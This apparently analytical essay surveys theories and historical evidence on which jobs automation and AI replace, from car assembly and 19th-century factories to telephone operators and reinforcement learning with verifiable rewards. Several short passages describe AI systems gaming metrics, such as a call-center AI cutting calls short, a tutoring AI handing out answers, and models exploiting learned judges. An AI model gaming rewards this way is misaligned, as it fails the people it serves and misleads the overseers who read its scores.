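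People's gains also depend on machines being unable to do some of the necessary work. If machines could also do the non-routine work, employers would pay people no more for it than the machines cost. Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that AI agents are moving in this direction. They say that earlier task-based studies assumed automation removes one task at a time and leaves a person to coordinate the rest, but an agent that delivers finished work also takes over the coordination. In their hypothetical example, software closes a company's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer corrects the errors of fifty such agents. The employer would then abolish the bookkeeping role and keep a small team for exceptions.

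Their numerical projections deserve little weight because they come from assumed adoption rates and keywords in task descriptions, not from observed job losses. The argument is sound if one reviewer can catch the errors of fifty agents, but the example simply assumes this.

Autor and Thompson predict that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert tasks in a job. When it removes the inexpert tasks, fewer people qualify for what remains, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, which pushes pay down and can increase employment. They illustrate the two outcomes with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did largely routine work. So even if routine tasks are automated first, that isn't enough to predict whether an occupation will shrink.

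In their framework, writing basic code is a chore for senior software engineers but the main skill of junior ones. They expect AI to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay, and possibly to draw in more people who know what they want to build but lack technical training. Such an influx fits poorly with the 13 percent cut in junior hiring at US companies adopting AI, mentioned earlier, although that figure is not specific to programmers. Employers may need fewer juniors even when more people could do the work, because the size of an occupation depends on demand as well as on who qualifies.

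### Why robots did not take over car assembly

Another objection is that the theory was unreliable even for the older machines it was built to explain. *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* (Krzywdzinski, 2022) argues that how routine a task is does not decide what companies automate. Its example is car assembly, where workers repeat short tasks all day and Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 98 percent. Yet the number of assembly workers in the German car industry rose from 113,100 in 1999 to 169,800 in 2018. In the United States it fell from 319,800 in 2007 to 248,600 in 2012, then climbed to 377,000 by 2018. German plants also employed more assembly workers per vehicle built, so higher output does not explain the increase there.

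He gives two technical reasons: the complexity of the whole process and the variety of products. A modern car has several thousand parts, some of them soft or flexible, and a robot that grips a metal panel well may be useless with a cable. Krzywdzinski's index of product launches by German carmakers, which also counts body and engine variants, ranged from 20 to 60 a year in the 1980s and from 80 to 190 in the 2010s. Each variant adds parts and steps for a machine to handle.

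Carmakers automated more of their production by simplifying the product. Volkswagen raised the automated share of assembly at its Zwickau plant from 12 to 30 percent when the plant switched to electric cars, which have a simpler powertrain. Tesla replaced 70 components in the underbody of a car with a single casting. Both advances came from redesigning the car, not from finding a more routine job to automate.

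Companies also differ in what they choose to automate. Between 2013 and 2018, German carmakers used about 50 percent more robots per hour worked than American or Japanese ones. Krzywdzinski attributes this to strategy. German companies wanted precision for expensive cars or high volumes of many models, while Toyota preferred simple, robust equipment so that it could adjust production to changing demand without building up stocks.

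The last part of Krzywdzinski's explanation is bargaining power. In the 1980s, German works councils cooperated with managers over new automation. American unions defended strict boundaries between trades to prevent job cuts, and the stalemate helped push companies toward simpler machinery. Hyundai automated heavily despite bitter conflict with its union, partly to depend less on skilled workers. Krzywdzinski reconciles these cases by arguing that hostile relations block ambitious automation only where labor is strong. That is plausible, but researchers could explain almost any result this way unless they measure labor's strength before the outcome is known.

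Much of the technical evidence fits the economic theory better than Krzywdzinski allows, if "routine" means codifiable. A worker may push the same soft cable into place hundreds of times a day and still be unable to say how it should feel when properly seated. Autor and colleagues classed tasks that rely on this kind of visual and motor skill as non-routine. They gave moving a windshield into place as an example of a routine task, and Krzywdzinski lists window assembly among the few steps that even cautious carmakers automate. The 98 percent forecast went wrong largely because it treated repetitive work as codifiable. Tesla's casting also illustrates Simon's point, since the company removed the need for flexibility instead of building a more flexible robot.

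The theory also has a better record across the whole economy than in car assembly. Autor and colleagues compared 140 American industries and found that those with more routine work in 1960 used more computers in 1997. On average, an industry whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher ranked about 19 places higher out of 100 in computer use. However, routineness accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries, so product design, strategy and unions could also matter a great deal. The comparison measured how many workers used a computer on the job, so it doesn't show which workers computers replaced.

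This defense does not account for differences between companies. German and Japanese carmakers make broadly similar products and can buy the same robots, yet they automate to different degrees. The model cannot explain this because it assumes a single price of computing and leaves out managers. Krzywdzinski's approach looks more useful for predicting which employer automates first.

He acknowledges that his examples come from the car industry and that the theory may need changes elsewhere. Product variety may be a smaller obstacle in offices. A new car model can require new tools and grippers, whereas a language model can handle a letter worded in an unfamiliar way without anyone rebuilding it. There is no similar reason to expect strategy and bargaining power to matter less in offices.

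### Whether managers find routine tasks or make them

In the economic model, technology determines how much routine work production needs, and employers respond to the price of computing. Braverman thought that managers create routine work by taking decisions away from workers. The two theories often predict that the same jobs will go first, but for different reasons. On the economists' account, a simple customer inquiry should be equally easy to automate whether or not a manager has ever scripted it, because somebody could write the rules. On Braverman's labor process account, the script itself matters because managers had to change the work to produce it.

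The theories were partly compatible when software needed explicit rules. A manager who had already written a procedure had done some of the programmer's work, and a standardized workplace gave the machine the controlled environment that Simon described. Autor and colleagues did not model changes in how work is organized, though they noted that such changes can reinforce the effects of computers. Krzywdzinski cites research by Belloc and colleagues, who found that workplaces with strong employee representation tended to have broader jobs with a lower estimated risk of automation. If representation causes that difference, bargaining over job design helps determine how routine jobs are, which economists take as given.

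Amazon's warehouses show the order of events that labor process theory predicts. According to Autor and Thompson, inventory software first removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, and employment grew enormously. Amazon now aims to replace more than half a million of these jobs with robots over the coming decades. But the order alone does not show that simplifying the jobs made the robots possible. Robots also had to get better at handling different objects, and cheap labor may have delayed the switch to them.

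Learning systems weaken the link to routinization in both theories. Developers still need a way to tell the system which of its answers are good, and even a thoroughly scripted task may not provide one.

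## The theory that AI replaces what can be measured and checked

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of automation on the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) They argue that AI takes over tasks whose inputs and results people can record as data, whether or not those tasks are routine. Wu (2026) writes in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a town hall in California, that "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized". On this view, education and prestige do not protect a job, and routinized jobs should go first only where routinization also made their results easy to measure.

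### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The theory compares two costs for every task i. The cost to automate is

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i is the amount someone would have to measure to solve the task. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and K_IP is private knowledge such as a company's records of unusual cases. Doubling K_C halves c_A, the cost of automating the task. Automation saves money when c_A is lower than w, the wage of a person doing the task.

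The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the checker's pay, S_nm is the checker's experience, and t_fb is the time until the result proves right or wrong. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while an investment in a new company may take years to succeed or fail. Employers pay for checking only if c_H is below B, the most they are willing to spend on it. A more experienced checker is not always cheaper, because pay can rise faster than experience. If one reviewer has twice the experience of another but earns three times as much, each check costs 50 percent more.

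The formula counts waiting time as a burden even when the reviewer needs only an hour to read the work. Catalini and colleagues include it because someone remains liable until the outcome is known. But how long an outcome takes to appear is different from how hard the work is to check. An engineer can check a bridge design by calculation long before anyone drives across the bridge. A program can pass all its tests in a second and still contain a flaw that takes weeks to find.

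The measurability gap is the difference between two shares of all tasks:

Δm = m_A − m_H

m_A is the share that AI can do for less than the wage, and m_H is the share that people can check within the budget. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because computing power grows faster than human experience. In a simplified version of the model, they rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and set c_A = i/K_C, which makes m_A equal to w × K_C until it reaches 1. If w is 1 and K_C rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply doubles from 40 to 80 percent. Nothing in that change helps people check more of them.

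The gap Δm can also be zero while AI does work that nobody checks. In an economy with ten tasks, AI might do six cheaply and people might be able to afford to check six, with only four tasks in both groups. The gap would then be zero, but two tasks would be cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the size of that unchecked group as the real source of risk.

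More seriously, the model defines a task as measurable by AI when automating it costs less than the wage, so within the model AI replaces measurable tasks by definition. The claim can be tested only if someone scores H_i before AI can do the task, and the paper provides no scale for that. Susskind's term "routinisable" had the same weakness. The equations state the assumptions precisely, but nobody has estimated them from data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that its economic theory was there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument.

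### Four zones

Combining the two costs gives four zones.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Low | Junior analyst who does market research |
| Runaway risk | Low | High | Engineer responsible for a very large program written by AI |
| Human artisan | High | Low | Restaurant dishwasher |
| Pure tacit | High | High | Investor in newly founded companies |

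Catalini and colleagues contrast an analyst, who gets feedback almost at once, with an investor, who may wait a decade for it. They also mention that checking every line of a huge AI-written program may not be worth the effort. Dishwashing is in the artisan zone because a person can see at a glance whether a plate is clean, but a language model cannot wash it.

Jobs can change zones. AI can write a persuasive case for an investment years before anyone knows whether the investment was good. If a fund accepts persuasive cases as evidence of skill, it may automate the investor's job, moving that job from the pure tacit zone to the runaway risk zone.

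The map predicts that AI will replace people wherever automation is cheap, but that people will lose oversight mainly where checking is expensive. Scripted work with quick, clear results would be in the safe zone, where checking is cheap enough for people to keep doing it. This contradicts the expectation that people lose oversight first in routinized work.

However, employers may not check everything they could afford to check. In the model, the budget B shrinks when someone else bears the cost of mistakes, so the same job can be in the safe zone at one company and at risk at another. Workers may also lose jobs in the safe zone, because in their career advice Catalini and colleagues expect AI to both do and check work that is easy to automate and easy to verify, with no person involved.

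Some checking jobs could disappear in the same way. Gan classifies the comparison of a document with a fixed standard as routine evaluation, and complex surgery as non-routine execution. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a check counts as ordinary execution once a program can perform it. So an inspector who works through a fixed checklist may be as easy to replace as the clerk whose work they check.

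### How automatic scores train a model

The way developers now train language models gives a technical reason to take measurement seriously. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model produces several candidate answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the process repeats with another question.

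A model may not be able to learn a task even when its answers are easy to check. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, compares each attempt at a problem with the average score across attempts. If a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. The larger the difference, the more strongly an attempt affects the update. If all eight fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that correct answers can be rare in this kind of training, which makes finding them a large part of the difficulty.

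*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that nobody has to show the model how to do a task, because it can try its own approaches and learn from the results. Developers then need neither explicit rules nor examples of people doing the task, although the model has usually learned a great deal from human text beforehand. Standardizing what the output must look like helps developers score the model's attempts, and matters much more than standardizing the worker's method.

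Mathematics and tested code fit this process well. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known result, or run code against its tests, within seconds. A failed attempt uses a little computing time and harms nobody.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows how much a model can gain from automatic scoring. The experiment trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check whether a program meets its specification. The model made eight attempts at each training problem, and software scored them. On problems kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.022 before training to 0.539 at the end, although it had been higher earlier in training. The score on the training problems had reached 0.752 by the end. The model clearly learned something from the automatic scores, but the late divergence between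 the two averages suggests that some of what it learned applied only to the training problems. The study cautions that higher rewards do not prove a better ability to write verified programs.

### Why repetition is not enough

A care worker may help people wash and dress many times a day. A language model cannot practice this in software, and a robot's failed attempts would take real time and could hurt someone. It is also hard to score whether the person felt safe and respected, and two good care workers might disagree.

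In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated how well reinforcement learning could train AI for each occupation. They had an AI model rate 17,951 task descriptions from O\*NET. Any task that needs a human body scored 0. Every other task received eight ratings from 1 to 10, on questions such as whether software can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. Their index converts the average of these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so an average of 5.5 becomes 50.

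About 44 percent of tasks scored 0 because they were physical. Dishwashers and housekeeping cleaners scored 0 overall, even though their work is repetitive. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76. Although power plant operators handle little text, they also ranked high because instruments quickly show the results of their actions.

The zeros result from a decision to leave robots out, so they don't show that machines can't learn physical work. Clark describes robots in San Francisco that use AI to fold laundry and pack online orders, though remote staff still step in to help with the laundry.

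The top of the ranking does little to distinguish between the theories, because data entry, payroll and order clerks have highly routinized jobs whose results are also easy to check. Routineness also affects the scores directly, because the AI raters were instructed to consider the occupation. For example, drafting letters counts as template-based work for a legal secretary but as high-stakes communication for a chief executive.

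The broader occupational groups are more informative. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56, slightly above office and administrative support at 53, even though programming is much less scripted than most clerical work. This ordering fits the measurability theory better than the routinization theory, but the difference is small, and ease of verification is only one of the eight ratings. Two other AI models produced nearly the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.97, though their agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink present the index as a measure of where pressure may build up, not as a forecast of job losses.

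### What metric-driven management leaves behind

Employers who use metrics to manage workers may already have some of the data needed for this kind of training. A call center can store the customer's request, what the agent said and clicked, and a result such as handling time or a satisfaction rating. Developers could train a model to imitate the best-rated agents and then use the rating as a reward. Some companies already record their staff at work to train AI.

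Records alone are not enough for reinforcement learning, though. A log shows how a customer responded to what the agent said, but not how the customer would have responded to other things a model might try. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains AI to operate computer programs, a usable task needs an instruction, a working environment, a fixed starting point, an example of the finished state, and a program that checks the result, returning 0 at the starting point and 1 at the finished state. The project built these tasks automatically because writing them by hand is expensive.

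Even a check that meets this condition can be wrong. Suppose the instruction is to schedule a meeting for Tuesday at three, and the check looks only for a new calendar entry. It correctly returns 0 before the meeting is scheduled and 1 afterward, but it would also return 1 for a meeting on Wednesday. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage that tests whether the check captures the instruction.

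Other features of routinized work could also make it easier to automate. A written procedure gives developers a list of things to check. Repetition spreads the cost of building a training environment over more work, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink argue that automation is not profitable without enough volume. They also point out that low wages weaken the financial case for automation, the same effect that complicated Braverman's theory.

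If this mechanism is right, routinization matters mostly because it produces scores and volume. This is still a hypothesis, and confirming it would require tracing one workplace's records into a trained system and then tracing that system's effect on the employer's hiring.

### The Codifier's Curse

Catalini and colleagues think experts help automate their own work when they check AI. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". A lawyer who corrects a contract drafted by AI leaves a record of what was wrong and how to fix it. The company can use that record to train the next version of the system, which then needs less correction.

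In the model, experts' checking and steering adds β × T_nm to the stock of knowledge each period, where T_nm is the time they spend on this work and β is how efficiently the company captures what they do. More knowledge lowers the cost to automate. If total knowledge rises from 10 to 12.5 units and computing power stays the same, that cost falls by 20 percent.

Experts could refuse to have their reviews recorded, but each has a reason to accept. Suppose an hour of recorded review pays an expert 100 today and lowers her later earnings by 10 a year forever. If she discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that loss is worth 200 today, so she should refuse. At 20 percent it is worth only 50, so she should accept. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to make experts act as if they had the higher discount rate, because if one refuses, a rival will sell similar knowledge.

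This would be another way for AI to enter work that no manager had ever routinized, because the experts' judgments would become data as the company adopted AI. But the curse is an extension of the theory, and the paper leaves it out of the core model's feedback loop to keep the mathematics manageable. Its strength depends on how much of an expert's reasoning can be recovered from the record. A system may learn little from a corrected clause if the lawyer changed it because of something the client said on the phone.

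The same records can also make oversight easier. The paper recommends that companies keep rejected drafts, near misses and engineers' reasons for blocking a release, because these records help people recognize errors. Whether the curse weakens oversight therefore depends partly on what companies do with the records and whether they still train juniors who can use them.

### When the number misses the purpose

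A recorded result may be a poor measure of good work. A call-center AI system rewarded for short calls could learn to end them before solving the caller's problem. Catalini and colleagues imagine a tutoring system that keeps students satisfied by giving them answers, so that they learn less. They connect such cases with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

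The problem is older than language models. The paper cites earlier research by Wu on companies facing rules that used a specific test, such as one with a crash-test dummy. Companies without strong internal alignment focused on the test instead of its broader aim. The paper also cites Zillow, a property company whose home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses.

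Poor metrics weaken the claim that AI does measured work well, because AI may score well without doing the work well. They are less of a problem for the claim that employers replace people in measured work, because an employer who sees only handling times may replace the human agents anyway. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes an incentive to use AI that satisfies visible metrics such as speed or volume without proper human checking. This prediction comes from the paper's model rather than from observations of companies.

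A bad metric can also make a job look safer than it is. Because the number is easy to read, managers may believe they are checking the work when they are checking only the number. Some human agents quietly stayed on the line with a confused customer despite the target, and replacing them would remove that discretion. On this argument, oversight could fail early in metric-driven workplaces, even though they fall in the safe zone. Repeated complaints might reveal the mistake if someone with authority reads them.

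### A boundary that moves

AI is also changing which tasks people can measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores answers against a list of criteria, only some of which need exact checks. For a reply to a customer complaint, a program might confirm the refund amount while an AI judge rates the tone. The method trains a model on fully and partly checkable tasks in the same loop. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) goes further and replaces exact checking with a learned checker for tasks without a definite reference answer.

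These methods cover more work but are less reliable. *Soft-SVeRL* says that exact rewards have worked well partly because the model being trained can't directly manipulate them. A learned judge may reward an answer that only sounds right. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so checking looks cheaper while more errors get through. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that human judgments are still necessary for subjective tasks, and that automatic rewards usually capture a narrow idea of quality even where they work.

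Researchers also disagree about how far measurement explains what AI can do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that AI's abilities are uneven because training provides no signal for some mental functions. Its examples include cognitive flexibility, emotional intelligence and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which are hard to infer from behavior and which benchmarks mostly don't measure. If this is right, AI should remain weakest at tasks whose results nobody can score.

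*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) provides evidence against a strong version of that idea. It drew on thousands of worker evaluations of how well AI handled labor-market tasks. AI was improving gradually across a wide range of text-based work, rather than advancing sharply in a few narrow activities. Its success rate also fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Models may carry over skills from tested problems to untested ones, or they may gain most of their office skills from human text. In either case, how easily a task can be scored would be less useful for predicting which office jobs AI can do first. It could still affect which jobs employers are willing to hand over, because they have to decide whether to trust the result.

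## Historical evidence from mechanization and computerization

Earlier machines spread over decades, so researchers can check whether managers standardized work before machines took it over. If standardization came first, it may have prepared the work for mechanization, as labor process theorists would expect. If it came with the machine or resulted from it, the presence of routine work alongside machinery does little to explain why the machine was adopted. The best-documented episodes include both sequences, sometimes within one industry.

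### Hand and machine labor in American factories

In 1894 Congress ordered the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery had changed the labor needed to make things. His study, Hand and Machine Labor, appeared in 1899 and covered 672 narrowly defined products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product, Wright's agents compared a producer using old-fashioned hand methods with an establishment using the latest machinery, and recorded who did each task, how long it took, and what tools and power they used. For about three quarters of the products, the agents could not find a suitable hand producer still working, so they relied on old records or on people who remembered the methods.

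The results filled almost 1,600 pages and were too much for Wright's own statisticians to analyze. Economists made little use of them until Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) analyzed a digital version in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*. In one example, a shoemaker making 100 pairs of men's laced shoes by hand did 72 different tasks, while a factory divided the same job into 173, of which 80 used steam power. The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a wooden form to build the shoe around, which took almost an hour per pair. The factory bought ready-made forms in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs, so it had standardized the product as well as the work.

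Wright's agents matched the two methods by giving each factory task a number and writing that number beside the hand task that did the same work. Some hand tasks had a single factory equivalent. Factories split others into several tasks, for example by sorting the leather for each part of the shoe separately. They also merged tasks, as when a heavy sewing machine attached the outer sole and locked the shoe's internal support in place in one operation, where the shoemaker had needed two. Some factory tasks, such as tending the steam engine, had no hand equivalent.

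Factories used power more often for the tasks they split, but that doesn't necessarily mean that dividing work prepared it for machines. In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) found steam or water power in 78 percent of split tasks and 48 percent of tasks that stayed whole. They counted a split task as mechanized if any part of it used power, so a task with more parts had more chances to qualify. If each part independently had a 48 percent chance of using power, a task split in two would qualify 73 percent of the time and a task split in three 86 percent, even if splitting had no effect on mechanization.

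The 2019 article allows a fairer comparison because it also counts factory tasks one by one.

| What factories did with the hand task | Power in any part of the matched work | Power in factory tasks counted singly |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it whole | 48% | 47% |
| Split it into several | 78% | 62% |
| Merged it with others into one | 74% | 81% |
| Rearranged several into several others | 88% | 66% |

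(The columns use slightly different samples and weights, so the figures for merged tasks differ.)

Split tasks still used power more often than whole ones when counted individually, but the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 15. Merged tasks used power most often. Many successful machines, like the pin-making machine Babbage described, did not copy the steps of the hand method.

These figures compare two end points, so they cannot show whether a factory split a task before it bought a machine or in order to suit the machine. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) give better evidence on the order in *De-skilling*. They point out that the division of labor was growing well before steam power spread widely in the decades after the Civil War, largely because better transport gave producers bigger markets. They also used job titles to estimate the skill of the people doing each task. Employers replaced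 skilled workers even in work that factories did without power, where the share of time contributed by skilled manual workers fell from 42 percent under hand methods to about 18 percent. Where factories did use power, the share fell further, from 44 to 8 percent.

In their preferred estimate, mechanization accounts for about 16 percent of the de-skilling. In a broader model, mechanization accounts for 8 percent and the division of labor for about 46 percent, though they do not claim that the latter figure is causal. These estimates support Braverman's view that reorganization can de-skill work without machinery, but they do not show that reorganization made the machinery possible.

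To estimate the effect of power, Atack and colleagues needed to know which tasks were technically suitable for it. A team member who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs in the task descriptions without looking at the study. The suitable group included cutting, sewing and stitching, and the other group included overseeing, finishing and marking. Factories were about 31 percentage points more likely to use power for suitable tasks. The common tasks in the suitable group were repetitive, while those in the other group depended on judgment, which fits the economic theory of routine work. However, the expert already knew which machines inventors had built, so the result does not show that anyone could have predicted mechanization from repetition alone.

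Mechanization at first mostly took work from artisans, who decided how to make a whole product, and gave it to factory workers who did one or two tasks beside a machine. Village blacksmiths who made rakes and plows lost that trade to specialized factories and turned to repairs or closed. Total manufacturing employment grew enormously, and the new factory jobs lasted until automation replaced them well into the twentieth century. The workers with the most discretion lost their work first because competitors with routinized production could undersell them. A forecast based only on how routine each job was would not have predicted this.

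Some producers avoided machines because machines would have forced them to standardize. *More Machinery, Less Labor?* describes nineteenth-century carriage makers who did not want equipment that would make it harder to try new designs, and engineering firms that resisted mechanization because it would limit them to standardized products.

The study also has some evidence on oversight. About a third of factory tasks were new, and roughly a fifth of those involved supervising work or inspecting finished goods. Factories needed these tasks because no single worker was responsible for the whole product. At a garden rake factory, one man inspected the rakes and oversaw the plant, which took him 24 minutes per dozen rakes, ten times as long as cutting the iron. Mechanized production therefore created jobs devoted to checking, although the data do not show how many faults the inspectors caught.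 Wright's agents also sought out the most modern factories, so inspection may have been less common elsewhere.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators had one of the most routinized jobs of the early twentieth century. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard and greeted callers with set phrases such as "Number, please." In large exchanges, some operators took callers' requests and others completed the connections. At busy times, the first group handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second handled 800 to 1,000. The work was easy to check because callers usually knew within seconds if the wrong person had answered.

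Local telephone switching took almost 90 years to automate. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local switchboard operators in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why it took so long.

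Part of the delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and worked no better than operators. It did not match operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

The larger obstacle was that operators' work was connected to nearly everything else the company did. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, and helped people who did not know how to reach someone. Replacing them required new telephones, new directories, different accounting, sometimes new buildings, and a new numbering system. Callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name and then given a four-digit number, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. It then had to teach the public to dial,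 using newspapers, radio, films and demonstrations.

The company had divided and timed operators' work long before it automated the job, but automation also required standardizing what callers did, which happened only when the machine arrived. Someone who studied only the operators' tasks would have missed most of the work that remained.

Cost explains much of the later delay. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and over a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, and automatic switching saved the most money in big cities. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7 percent of cities outside the 500 largest. The operators' tasks were similar in both groups of cities, so the routineness of the job cannot explain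 the difference.

As a regulated monopoly, AT&T may have had little reason to cut costs, but Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation rewarded investment in equipment because AT&T could use that investment to justify higher prices. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal organizations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does not show how quickly competing companies would have automated.

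Conversion to dial telephone service was abrupt once it reached a city. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city's first switch to dial. They used family-tree records to follow women between censuses, including those who changed their names at marriage, and compared operators with similar working women in the same neighborhoods and in cities that had not yet switched. Ten years later, women who had been operators in converted cities were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

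Women who entered the labor market later were no less likely to have a job. More of them became secretaries or restaurant workers, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of significantly lower wages in those local labor markets. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Great Depression. A study of young women's overall employment would have found little lasting damage, even though many operators lost their careers.

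In their earlier paper, Feigenbaum and Gross found that operator employment fell by nearly half in cities where AT&T automated telephone service, while the small numbers of managers and quality-control staff grew. The remaining operators were older on average, probably because the calls that still needed a person were harder. AT&T also had to find new ways to monitor calls and help callers, since operators had done both while connecting calls.

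### Two equally routine office jobs

Computers later changed office work in ways that a routineness score would not have predicted. In Autor and Thompson's study of 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, software took over different parts of accounting clerks' and inventory clerks' jobs.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What software took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
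| What people still did | Complex reconciliation and problem-solving | Mainly counting and stocking |
| Change in wages | +39% | −13% |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise, meaning specialized knowledge that most workers lack. Accounting clerks kept the expert part of their job, while inventory clerks lost it. Automation therefore changed both the supply of qualified workers and the demand for them, so wages and employment could move in opposite directions.

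They measured expertise by analyzing the vocabulary of job descriptions, treating rare, specialized words as a sign of expert tasks. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent. This method can detect changes inside an occupation, but it may miss skills that people describe in ordinary words. For example, "calming an upset patient" contains no technical terms, but the skill can take years to learn.

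An occupation that loses tasks tends to lose both employment and pay, because there is less for people to do. This effect can strengthen or offset the effect of the change in expertise.

Expertise probably explains only part of what happened to the two jobs. For easier entry and lower pay alone to explain the growth in inventory work, employers would have had to respond to a 13 percent fall in wages by almost tripling their staff. The growth of online retail and its warehouses probably contributed a great deal. The rise in accounting clerks' average pay may also overstate individual clerks' gains, because the average rises when lower-paid clerks leave.

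Employment in routine occupations fell substantially overall, so a forecast based on routineness would often have predicted the direction of change correctly. But it would have grouped these two jobs together and missed the very large growth of one of them. It also would not have shown whose wages would rise, since that depends on whether the routine tasks are the ones that require expertise. Autor and Thompson argue that routine tasks often did require expertise in basic clerical and assembly work, while in professional jobs they were more often supporting chores such as filing.

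Occupations also differed in whether standardization or software came first. Bookkeepers followed written rules for centuries before they had computers. In inventory work, as in the Amazon warehouses discussed earlier, software came first and simplified the job.

### Routine work in jobs not classed as routine

Eurofound's comparison of 1995 and 2015 suggests that a fixed index of routine-task intensity goes out of date. Standardization, which Eurofound measured by whether workers had to meet numerical targets and precise quality standards, changed more than repetition did. The shift of employment away from standardized jobs should have lowered average standardization by 1 point on a 100-point scale, but workers' reports show that it rose by 5.8 points, to nearly 60. Work within jobs must therefore have become more standardized by roughly 7 points.

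Managers, professionals and clerical workers were among the groups reporting the largest increases in routine. Suppose a professional occupation's routine score rose from 30 in 1995 to 50 in 2015, and an employer then automated some of its work. A researcher using the 1995 score would classify the automated work as non-routine, even though managers might have spent twenty years standardizing it, and would therefore underestimate the importance of routinization. A researcher using only the 2015 score could overestimate its importance if computers had caused the increase.

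Computers may well have caused some of these changes, because they process standardized information and give employers a reason to collect more of it. Eurofound also suggests subcontracting and performance benchmarking as causes. It compares the changes to Taylor's methods in factories and bureaucratic management in offices, which made work more routine before earlier rounds of automation, and speculates that they may be preparing professional work for automation too. The data stop in 2015, so they cannot be used to test this. They are also self-reported, and workers may have become more aware of targets as companies made them more visible.

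Qualitative studies of workplaces give another reason not to treat a routine-intensity index as a record of automation. Krzywdzinski (2026), in *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens*, reviewed 77 studies based on interviews, observation and archives, and found no universal effect of automation on skill, workload or task complexity. The effects depended on the technology, managers' strategies, workers' influence and existing routines. He argues that many economists rely too heavily on routine intensity as a direct proxy for automation, when it is an expert judgment about what machines could do. His review left out employment effects, so it cannot show how well the index predicts job losses.

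### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI could spread faster than mechanical telephone switches did. AT&T had to install equipment in one exchange after another, and small towns waited because the savings there were low. A small company can rent the same AI model as a large one over the internet. Language models also require less standardized behavior from their users. Callers had to learn to dial before they could use a mechanical switch, but they can speak to an AI system in their own words.

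The problem of connected tasks is more likely to carry over to AI. Feigenbaum and Gross observed that companies had adopted AI quickly for narrow purposes such as product recommendations and fraud detection, and more slowly in complex settings such as drug discovery. An employer that gives an AI system a clerk's main task must still decide who handles complaints, exceptions and billing. The telephone case suggests that automation may come first where a task has few connections to other tasks or where its cost is growing fast, as well as where the task is routine.

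AI may also reverse the division of labor encouraged by nineteenth-century factories, which rewarded people for mastering one or two tasks. Atack and colleagues suggested in 2019 that workers facing AI and robots might do better with several unrelated skills, since no single job would be safe. They also thought AI could make it cheaper to reassign tasks. If so, a job's current boundaries may be a poor predictor of which parts of it a person will still do.

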